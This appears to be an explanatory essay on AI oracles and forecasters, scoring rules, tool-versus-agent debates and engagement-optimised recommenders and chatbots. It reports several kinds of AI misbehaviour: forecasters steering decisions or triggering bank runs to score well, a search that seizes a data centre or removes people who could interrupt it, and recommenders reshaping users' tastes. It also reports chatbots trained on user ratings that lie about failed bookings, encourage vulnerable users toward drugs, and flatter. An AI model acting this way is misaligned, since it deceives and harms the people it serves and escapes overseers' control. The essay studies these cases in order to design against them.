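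The error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Under the Brier loss with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast *f* can be wrong by at most *L*·|*f* − ½|, where *L* is the most the real chance can change per point of change in the forecast. The coin's eight-point error reaches this limit, since 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.100. These were toy models, so the figure is weak evidence of how far off a forecaster of real events would be.

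For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. However, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any such rule penalizes mistakes exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. An AI trained with it might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even for yes-or-no questions, the rule rewards some self-consistent forecasts more than others, so the forecaster might still announce the run.

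### Would training produce such a forecaster?

These theorems assume a forecaster that minimises its loss through its effect on events, and don't establish that training would create one. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), employees disagree over whether it would. An intern argues that a forecasting machine will face several self-consistent forecasts and must choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's outputs toward what was later observed, whereas reinforcement learning would seek reward more strategically. The machine's forecasts might therefore cycle instead of settling on a self-fulfilling prophecy.

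An economist in the story compares the machine to a prediction market, where people trade on whether events will happen. A trader who moves the price from 10% to 90% before an event earns more than one who moves it from 85% to 90%, so traders who can secretly cause events profit from surprises. If parts of the machine competed in this way, they might make the world harder for their rivals to predict, which is the opposite of what the loss-minimising forecaster does. Demski later said he was very uncertain and didn't stand behind any character's view. In Oesterheld and colleagues' market model, forecasts end up close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight.

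A forecaster may also find self-consistent forecasts by reasoning. In an example from *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, the forecaster predicts X, then notices that an announcement of X would lead to X′ instead. Because its forecasts have usually come true, it replaces X with X′, and it repeats this until the forecast matches the outcome. It doesn't need to know that it is the one making the announcement. *Predictors as Agents* argues that a powerful predictor will learn that its predictions affect its future inputs, and must then output a self-consistent forecast, or fixed point, to be accurate. Any fixed point would meet that requirement, so comparing 99% with 2% and selecting the one with the lower loss is a further step.

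*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways that predictions could come to be selected for their effects. The model might search over possible predictions and compare their expected scores, either because engineers built it that way or because it learned to. Developers or competition might favour the models with the best records, including those that did well by influencing events. A model trained entirely on historical data might behave differently once it could affect the outcome. Or developers might stop using gradient-based training, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its error. Only the first two clearly explain where the selection would come from. The third is harder to assess, because we can't tell from historical data whether a model learned to report what will happen or to minimise its loss by any means available.

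### A separate forecast for each decision

Forecasters can avoid some self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions by stating what will happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example about Covid. If the forecast puts the chance of many cases above 50%, policymakers impose social distancing and cases stay low. If the forecast chance is lower, they do nothing and cases rise. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can correctly state that there will be few cases with distancing and many without it. If all we know is which things influence which, such correct forecasts are guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response.

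But the forecaster may still influence the decision. Suppose the bank's managers can calm depositors in two ways. Plan A works with probability 50% and plan B with probability 25%, and the managers will adopt whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, they choose A, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims A has only a 20% chance, they choose B, and the expected loss falls to 0.1875. The managers see an accurate forecast for B and never find out whether A would have worked, because they don't try it. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such incentives to misreport in general, even when each outcome depends only on the decision.

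One proposal is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small for the forecaster to gain from a worse decision, so designers need to know that the options differ by at least some minimum amount. They also need to write down what the decision-maker wants, which brings back the problem of specifying values.

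Their other solution is to score only the forecaster's error and leave out the event's unpredictability. In the bank run, 99% and 2% would then both have a loss of zero, and the forecaster would have no reason to choose between them. To separate error from bad luck, though, the scorer has to observe several outcomes after the same forecast and decision. For *n* outcomes, of which a share *p̂* are runs, an estimate that is correct on average is

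$$(\hat{p}-f)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}$$

With a single bank, *n* is 1 and the formula divides by zero. To use it, a newspaper would need many similar banks whose depositors respond in the same way.

Hudson instead uses two or more forecasters and scores each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy score of the others. A decision that makes events easier to predict raises every forecaster's accuracy equally, so no forecaster gains by steering the managers toward it. For each plan, the managers use the more favourable forecast. If both forecasters understated plan A's prospects, either could gain by telling the truth, because the managers would then choose A and the other's forecast would be wrong. In toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate decisions, and models that had already learned to do so stopped after the same training.

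The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the real probabilities. If one of them understood plan B better than its rival, it could score higher by steering the managers toward B. The economist in Demski's story has a similar worry. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in that model.

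### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, one of two designs by Armstrong and O'Rourke, prevents readers' reactions from affecting the machine's reward. Each time the machine answers a question, there is a small chance of an erasure event, in which nobody sees the answer. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the machine for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the machine gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

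Let *F* be the quantity people want to know, *o* the machine's answer, *S* a proper scoring rule and *E* the erasure event. The expected reward for *o* is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = \Pr(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E, o] = \Pr(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$$

The second step holds because an unread answer can't change *F*, so *o* can be dropped from the right of the bar. The score still depends on the answer, and the best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads it. If the bank has a 2% chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing, the machine answers 2%. It may be as capable as the forecaster that announced the run, and maximize reward just as strongly, but frightening depositors no longer raises its score. So a machine can be driven by a utility function and still have no incentive to steer its readers.

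The answer describes a world in which nobody read it, which may differ from the world of its readers. If the chance of a bank run was 60% without a published forecast, the machine would answer 60%, and publication would raise the chance to 99%. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network on the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

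The design also needs questions with measurable answers. To learn whether a medical treatment works, people must test it when an erasure occurs. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, since the first might predict the second's answer and the effect of publishing it. The automatic grader must be impossible to manipulate. Learning is slow because only erased answers provide feedback. If one answer in a hundred is erased, a thousand graded examples require about 100,000 questions.

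*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the machine uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The paper notes that forecasts of risks should be self-negating, because a warning is meant to prevent what it predicts. An unread-answer forecast works well for this because it states what will happen if nobody receives the warning. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a design for an AI without goals, also addresses the problem of forecasts that affect what they predict.

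### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but limits what the machine can print. Its designers write a fixed list of answers they believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. They can instead allow every message shorter than the length they think a dangerous one would need. A list of all five-bit messages, for instance, has 32 entries. The machine can't print a message that persuades people to release it unless that message is on the list.

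This prevents escape but not self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the list contains "run" and "no run", the machine earns a reward for being right, and depositors respond as before. A forecast of "run" comes true 99% of the time and a forecast of "no run" 98% of the time, so the machine still announces a run, and this one-bit answer is enough to cause a panic.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer stays the same whether or not the machine gives one. The bank question fails because "no run" would be the best answer if the machine announced nothing. A question about which company's shares will do best next week might pass if one company is far ahead, but not if the machine could push any of several companies into first place by naming it.

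The short list also rules out explanations and any solution that the people who wrote it didn't think of. It can still cover questions whose answers are hard to grade. For example, to find the most promising research project, people could fund the machine's choice and one picked at random, then reward the machine by how much better they judge its choice to be. But a project may do well partly because the machine recommended it, and comparing it with an unrecommended project won't reveal this. To check that such a question is safe, people need to know what would have happened without the recommendation. The counterfactual oracle design provides this information by hiding the machine's answers.

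## A very hard question, and goals inside the search for an answer

Hiding a machine's answers from readers, or limiting the answers to a short list, doesn't restrict what the machine does while it works on a question. Tallinn raised this problem on 17 May 2011, in one of the emails that he and Karnofsky published. As a test for people who thought they had designed a safe oracle, he asked what it would do if someone asked it whether P equals NP. This is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, and mathematicians had been trying to answer it for forty years. Tallinn's other example was whether a given program ever stops. A machine that tries to find out by running the program may wait forever.

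The test assumed that the oracle prefers a future in which the question has an answer, that it contains powerful parts that work toward that future, and that it may know the laws of physics better than we do. Tallinn wanted the designer of such a machine to explain what guarantees that the computation has no harmful side effects. Under his assumptions this is a fair demand, because every extra processor would improve the machine's chances of finding an answer, and the machine might know ways to build processors that its designers had never thought of.

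Karnofsky replied in one line that the test sounded reasonable for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. He evidently didn't think it applied to his own program, a short loop that scores actions and reports the best one. Its dataset and list of actions stay fixed, and nothing in its code ranks answering a question above leaving it unanswered. If a user asked it about P and NP, it would presumably use only the memory and processors it already had, and either print a guess or run until somebody switched it off.

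Karnofsky could reasonably reject the first assumption, since Tallinn called it obvious without arguing for it. The second is harder to dismiss. On 25 May Tallinn suggested that a good enough predictor has to contain a full oracle, because it can't predict well in any field where it can't answer the questions that come up. To predict whether a bank's encryption will stay secure for the next ten years, for example, the program has to estimate whether certain mathematical problems have fast solutions. So it may run into very hard questions even if no user asks one, and Karnofsky didn't specify in his sketch how the prediction function would deal with them.

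Tallinn's remedy was a machine that has little contact with its surroundings and in which every part stops at a good enough result. An oracle that stops once its answer is 99% likely to be true will finish, but one that maximises that probability never will, because more checking can always raise it, for example from 99.9% to 99.99%. Tallinn thought both conditions could be hard to meet, partly because a maximiser is easier to program. The limit on contact seems more important, since a machine that only needs 99% could still get there by taking over other computers if that was the first method it found.

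### Deciding how to think

Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had claimed in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its input, choose an answer from all possible responses, and improve its own code until it is intelligent enough. Almost every arrangement of a computer's memory is useless for this, so a process that reliably produces good answers hits a very small target.

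Yudkowsky thought people miss this because their own answers come easily. When a stranger asks a woman the time and she says "7:30", she wants to answer but doesn't notice wanting to. She can answer only because she once bought a watch and learned as a baby to turn her head.

Karnofsky found the passage vague. He complained that it didn't address the comparison with modern software, which challenges the idea that a powerful search can't run as a tool. He also noticed that Denis Bider and Shane Legg, who had commented on the post in 2008, seemed to have something like a tool in mind, and that nobody had resolved the discussion.

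Ordinary software can hit small targets. A program that factors the product of two ten-digit primes has to find one of two numbers among nine billion, and it can do this by trying one divisor after another. It doesn't plan what to learn or try to acquire a second computer. The size of the target measures how good the search is, but we can't infer from it what else the program would do to succeed.

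Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection, writing that people could quibble about terminology but that a strong pressure toward answers had to exist somewhere in the machine. That is true of the factoring program too, if the pressure is just its method of trying divisors. In 2008 he also assumed an oracle that improves its own code. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he classed Karnofsky's design as a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself, so this part of the earlier argument doesn't apply directly to that design.

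The 2008 post argues more convincingly that side effects are hard to forbid. Yudkowsky considered a proposal to give the oracle infinitely negative utility for any effect on the world, apart from what it tells its programmers. But thinking is a physical process. A spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, and a commenter recalled that programmers used to make older drives creep across the floor. If every possible computation has some effect, every option scores minus infinity, and the machine has no basis for choosing between them. Designers could exempt small effects, but they would then have to define which effects count. A contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* wrote that "Most math kills you, safe math is rare and hard", and doubted that calling a design a tool makes such definitions any easier.

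### Searches that surprise their owners

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom accepted that ordinary software works like a tool, but explained why more advanced software might not. Usually a programmer understands a task well enough to write down the steps. With more advanced software, the programmer may specify only what counts as success and use a search to find the steps. Bostrom thought this would become dangerous once the search was powerful and general enough to amount to general intelligence.

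One danger is that the search finds a solution that meets the criterion in a way nobody wanted. If the criterion is smiling faces, a machine that acts on its own might cover the planet with microscopic ones. An oracle would only report its solution, but people who carried it out could get an equally bad result.

Even weak searches can find solutions that surprise their designers. In one of Bostrom's examples, researchers wanted an oscillator without a capacitor, which had seemed indispensable. They used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the versions that work best. It found a circuit that looked to them as if it shouldn't work. The circuit used tracks on its board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers in the laboratory, which it then amplified. The search had no model of radio or of the laboratory, but it could find this solution because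 the researchers tested each circuit on a physical board. The same circuit would have failed in a simulation without radio waves.

Bostrom's other worry was that the search might come to involve planning. A sophisticated program might start by working out which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its processors. It would look for a plan likely to produce a solution in the time available. If it were capable enough, it might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it.

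He suggested that an explicitly agent-like structure could therefore make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent, since people would at least know where its goals were. That seems right if the alternative is a search that nobody understands. But building an agent whose goals are in one known place takes a great deal of understanding, and developers who had it could probably also build a search whose options they know.

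### The same rule with a longer list

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "goal" for different parts of a program. It can mean a test that ends a search. For example, a program could look for a proof of a statement by generating every string of symbols in order of length and stopping at the first valid proof. It needs only a proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. But with 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so this program would never reach an interesting proof.

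To do better, a program needs a rule for deciding how to spend its computing time, and people may call that rule a goal too. Suppose the program starts with only the first two options in this table and has a rough idea of how well each works.

| Option | Chance of finding a proof | Hours needed | Chance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try an algebraic method | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Search through known lemmas | 30% | 3 | 10% |
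| Take over a data centre and run more methods there | 60% | 2 | 30% |

If the options succeed or fail independently, the program finishes soonest on average by trying the option with the highest chance of success per hour first. It can expect to work for 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 hours before it finds a proof or runs out of options if it starts with the algebraic method, and 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 hours in the other order. This program needs estimates of its own performance, which the first program didn't. It also picks steps for their predicted effects, so Yudkowsky was right that deciding how to think can require a goal. But the effects it compares are all inside the computer, and neither of its two options would stop anyone from switching it off.

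The third row is a plan that extends beyond the program's own computer. The program's rule already ranks it first, so nobody has to supply a new goal. But to list this plan, the program needs abilities it didn't need before. It has to represent its own computer as one machine among many and invent steps that its programmers never listed. The 60% estimate will be badly wrong unless the program can predict how passwords, guards and administrators will hinder the plan. It also needs some means of acting, such as a network connection or a reader who does what it suggests.

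A program that predicts the results of city policy would already have much of this knowledge. Karnofsky's fixed list of actions wouldn't exclude the third row either, because it lists things people might do for the user, not steps the program might take while computing. A fixed menu of computing methods would exclude it, but would also rule out any better methods the program could have invented. Disconnecting the network would help too, although the circuit that became a radio had no network connection. Bostrom's scenario is possible if a search acquires all these abilities, but he doesn't establish how likely that is.

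### An oracle that knows only mathematics

A commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed the theorem prover that scores higher for faster answers and is reset after every problem, calling it a math oracle. It has the first two kinds of goal and lacks nearly everything it would need for the third. It knows its own source code, and it can write and run any program in an idealised computing environment.

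The machine is designed for problems like Tallinn's question about P and NP. It has a hard problem to solve and can design better versions of itself, which could lead to rapid self-improvement. The commenter still considered it provably safe, because its only information is the axioms, the statement, its own code and a description of the environment. Very different worlds could contain those four things, and the commenter thought even AIXI couldn't infer from them what the real world was like. The reset prevents the machine from collecting clues over many questions. Its objective also has an exact definition that doesn't mention people or their values.

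Measuring time in cycles of the virtual environment also helps, because faster computers outside it would not change the math oracle's score, even if the oracle somehow learned about data centres. It could raise its score by tampering with the cycle count, but it would first have to discover how the real computer stores that count.

Still, "provably" is too strong. Source code is evidence about the people who wrote it, especially if they gave its variables English names. The commenter's argument also assumes that the real computer behaves like the idealised one. If a chip sometimes made errors that depended on heat or voltage, a search running on it might end up using them, much as the evolved circuit used radio signals. But it would do so without planning to, which seems much less dangerous than exploiting the errors deliberately.

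The limits that make this machine safe also prevent it from doing very much. It couldn't compare bridge designs or identify which theorems an engineer needs. It could print a formal proof but, having no information about its readers, couldn't adapt an explanation to them. It might also never finish, because some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. The commenter suggested that it could then output a proof of undecidability, but such a proof generally needs stronger assumptions than the axioms. Designers would therefore have to add a time limit.

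A critic replied that discoveries in abstract mathematics wouldn't change the world, and that the machine would become interesting only when people gave it some physics. It could solve many engineering problems with real physics and no facts about Earth, and could become very dangerous with enough knowledge of humans. The proposer answered that mathematics is immensely useful by itself, and that the main purpose would be to study a superintelligence safely. The proposer also thought that low-level physics was indistinguishable from mathematics. The critic disagreed, because useful physics identifies the particular universe we live in. The critic's argument seems better, since the math oracle is safe largely because it lacks that information.

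### Optimisation confined to a task

Drexler thought that systems with far more practical uses could also be safe. He expected superintelligence to take the form of many AI services, such as translation or engineering design, that together cover whatever people want done. Each would do a task limited in space, time and scope. Drexler argued that optimising a system more strongly for a limited task makes it less capable in general, though people often assume the reverse. For example, a race car is built for speed and can't carry a load of passengers.

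For AI systems, the scarce resource is computing power. Drexler's proposal amounts to scoring each candidate design by something like

$$J = S - \lambda C - \mu E$$

Here *S* is how well the design performs its task, *C* is the computing power it uses and *E* is its unintended effects on people. The designers choose the weights λ and μ, and they can penalise computing far more heavily than its actual cost justifies. Suppose a translation system contains a route planner that uses 2 points of computing and adds nothing to its translations. Optimisation removes the planner, and stronger optimisation does so more reliably. Drexler concluded that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

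A finite penalty for side effects also avoids the problem with Yudkowsky's infinite penalty, because different options still get different scores. Designers still have to decide which effects count. Drexler suggested they use models trained on large collections of people's opinions to predict human approval.

He didn't assume that anyone would be able to read the calculations inside these systems. Developers can instead control what information goes in, and even a very clever system can't infer a Wikipedia article from physics that contains no language. They can also watch which other services a system uses. A program that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, but starting to use one for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

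The main objection is that the cost term removes only what the task doesn't need. If the translation system's developers measure *S* by human ratings, a model of the raters' tastes might add 5 points to *S* and lose 2 to the cost term, so optimisation would keep it. A system that has to cure a disease or run a company may need to plan years ahead and predict how people will behave. Stronger optimisation would then improve those abilities, and a λ high enough to exclude them would also make the system worse at its job.

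Developers can divide a large job among narrow services, as Drexler recommended, but something still has to make the parts fit together. He granted that people could combine services into a complete agent, and that harmful agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally, much as evolution produced capable agents from simpler ancestors. He expected researchers to meet such problems routinely and learn from them, and he thought this was very different from suddenly confronting a single powerful machine.

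Drexler saw special risks in systems that have human-like skills and deal directly with the world, compared with systems for tasks like theorem proving. One of his examples was XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with people and making conversations as long as possible. A program with that task has to model what keeps someone talking, and stronger optimisation improves the model.

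## Recommendation systems, which rank options for people every day

Social media feeds come close to the machine Karnofsky described. They score items and display them in order, and people decide what to do with them. But many of these feeds, like XiaoIce, are optimized for a measure that rewards holding people's attention.

### How a feed ranks posts

The social network X released the code for its main feed in January 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. As X describes it, the program gathers posts from accounts a user follows and from the rest of the network. A model based on the language model Grok predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post, and the program ranks the posts by a weighted combination of these probabilities:

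$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_k w_k \Pr(\text{user does } k \mid \text{feed displays post } i)$$

Here *k* is a response such as a like or a reply, and *w*ₖ is how much that response counts. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20. A political insult with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.34, so the system ranks it above the photo. If a reply counted only 2, the photo would rank higher, with 0.12 to the insult's 0.10. The company sets these weights, whereas Karnofsky's user supplies the standard.

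A feed's score also differs from a route planner's because it depends on the option being shown. A road takes 40 minutes whether or not a map lists it, but nobody can reply to a post they haven't seen. The feed therefore uses an if-shown score, which predicts how the reader will respond if shown the post, so the program picks posts for their effect on the reader. This is enough to make it favour misleading headlines, but the score counts only the reader's response to that post and nothing that happens afterward.

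Engineers then retrain the model on what people did. If they fit it to each impression (one display of one item) separately, training rewards only accurate prediction of the response to that impression. It gives no extra reward for showing a post that changes what someone likes next month, so the model has no incentive to change its users. It may still change them by accident, since people can acquire a taste for whatever the feed keeps showing them.

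Training a recommendation model for long-run engagement rewards it for changing users' tastes in ways that lead to more clicks. Suppose a cooking video has a 10% chance of a click and leaves the user's tastes alone. A conspiracy video has an 8% chance, but showing it raises the chance of a click on each of the next ten videos from 10% to 12%. A ranker that maximizes expected clicks on the first video alone shows the cooking video. A ranker that maximizes expected clicks over all eleven shows the conspiracy video, because the expected total is 1.28 clicks rather than 1.10, even though the user is less likely to click on the first video.

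### When training starts to reward changing the users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how a system might come to influence its users without anyone changing its stated objective. If engineers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can score better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a system learns to behave as though the incentive weren't there, and they studied which training methods keep the incentive to influence users hidden.

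In one of two very small tests, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move:

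| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step. But a program that always defects averages −½, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The programs were supposed to maximize only the current reward, so they passed the test if they defected.

With ordinary training, programs almost always passed both tests. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains several programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Each program's own training still gave no credit for later rewards, but the copying step did, because a program that had made a sacrifice earlier was in a better position when the programs were scored. Larger populations and more frequent copying led to more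 failures.

Programs also failed for reasons other than looking further ahead. Some failed even when the copying happened after every step, apparently because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, which raises its current reward. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs without any copying, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time in those runs. It tended to repeat its moves, so cooperation was mostly followed by a reward of 0 and defection by −½, and it never properly learned that defecting gives a higher reward.

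The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a program makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to whichever program arrives next. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and copying was very frequent.

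It did not work well in a toy news recommender, where showing an article to a user increased that type of user's interest in similar articles, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on users.

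Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers change. But two recommenders with the same code for scoring articles and the same measure of accuracy treated their users differently because engineers had selected them differently, so reading a recommender's objective isn't enough to predict how it will treat its users.

### Simulated users with movable tastes

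Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied rankers that explicitly aim at long-run engagement. They described such rankers as a growing trend, usually based on reinforcement learning, and cited notable work at YouTube and Meta. In their simulation, each user's tastes are represented as a direction on a circle and gradually shift to suit what the feed shows. Users with particular tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage.

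Carroll and colleagues scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a feed that picked items at random. They treated the random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Ranker | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
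| Trained on long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run ranker got the most engagement, but its users had come to like things they would originally have valued at about nothing. An engagement chart would show only the first column, where this ranker looks best. The ranker trained on the next choice pushed tastes in the same direction, though much less, so a short horizon reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

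The penalty added the other two columns to the training objective, so their improvement isn't surprising. It also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the users on records of their past choices and tested rankers on it. A company could do the same before using a new ranker on real people. The penalised ranker did almost as well when it was trained with this model.

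The researchers chose a setting in which a long-run ranker would score higher by changing its users' preferences, and they acknowledged that not every real setting works this way. The random feed is also a questionable standard, because someone who learns to love opera from good recommendations counts as a shifted user, just like someone who learns to love conspiracy videos.

### What feeds do to real users

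Experiments on real people have mostly found small effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

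Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. The likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. Those experiments replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, and removing a ranker can't reveal changes that persist without it.

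*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site the researchers built to resemble YouTube. In the main design, some viewers got recommendations mostly from the same political side as the video they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their attitudes. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments could not rule out effects from years of viewing. They also could not rule out effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

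Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports a ten-day experiment from 2024 with 1,256 users of X. Moving hostile political posts up or down changed people's feelings toward the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankers for six months with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Together, the five reduced the gap in people's warmth toward their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100, roughly what two and a half years of rising polarisation had added. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues could change only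 desktop feeds, so a platform that adopted these rankers might see larger effects.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides the clearest field evidence about retraining. It reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed how people behaved, the recommender learned from their behaviour and changed the mix of categories in their feeds, and engagement was still different after the campaign ended. The recommender prolonged the campaign's effects because it treated a temporary reaction as information about what people like, although nobody had designed it to do so.

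These results are evidence against the idea that feeds transform the politics of most of their users. They are much weaker evidence about incentives, because none of the experiments compared a ranker trained on single impressions with one trained on long-run engagement. A feed can shift opinions even if nothing in its training rewards the shift, as may have happened on X. An average over thousands of users would also barely change if a system manipulated 2% of them and treated the rest well.

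### Chatbots trained on a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested for that in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. The conversations began from about 128,000 starting points in four kinds of situation.

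In one of them, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating when the chatbot admits the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy conversations, simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging them to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and it learned to do so. It also learned to play down the dangers when users asked whether to try something risky, and to agree with extreme political views. These habits appeared within a few rounds.

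The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond this way, while the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from hints about their character and encouraged only them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as much as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but didn't help much with the therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking case it stopped the lies, but the chatbot began discouraging people from booking, which is harder to spot. The hospital's if-shown machine responded to the doctor similarly, in that it searched for something the check would miss.

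Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and decided in advance which ones would reward bad advice. Their experiment therefore shows what training will do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Some real people very likely do give a thumbs-up to bad advice they wanted to hear.

The therapy and political conversations were only one reply long, so the model, like the bridge oracle, could gain from influencing its reader without a long horizon.

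It is less clear whether the trained model chose its replies for their effects. When the researchers asked it to reason before answering, it sometimes wrote openly about manipulating users, nearly always with the justification that this was for their own good. But written reasoning may not match the process that produces an answer. The model might instead have learned a habit of encouraging anyone who sounds dependent, because such replies had earned good ratings. That habit would harm those users just as much, even if the model never predicted what they would do next.

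Meta tried approval training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. About one message in a thousand received one. They added this prediction to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety at two strengths. In a live test, the weaker version increased hearts by 9.7% and the stronger one by 28%.

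The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly". Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the stronger version. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and when training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began adding goodbyes like "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies. This failure is much milder than lying about a booking, but it has the same cause. The chatbot learned a way to get the reaction that had little to do with helping anyone.

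### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

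OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company hedged its account with "may have" and "likely", and it didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

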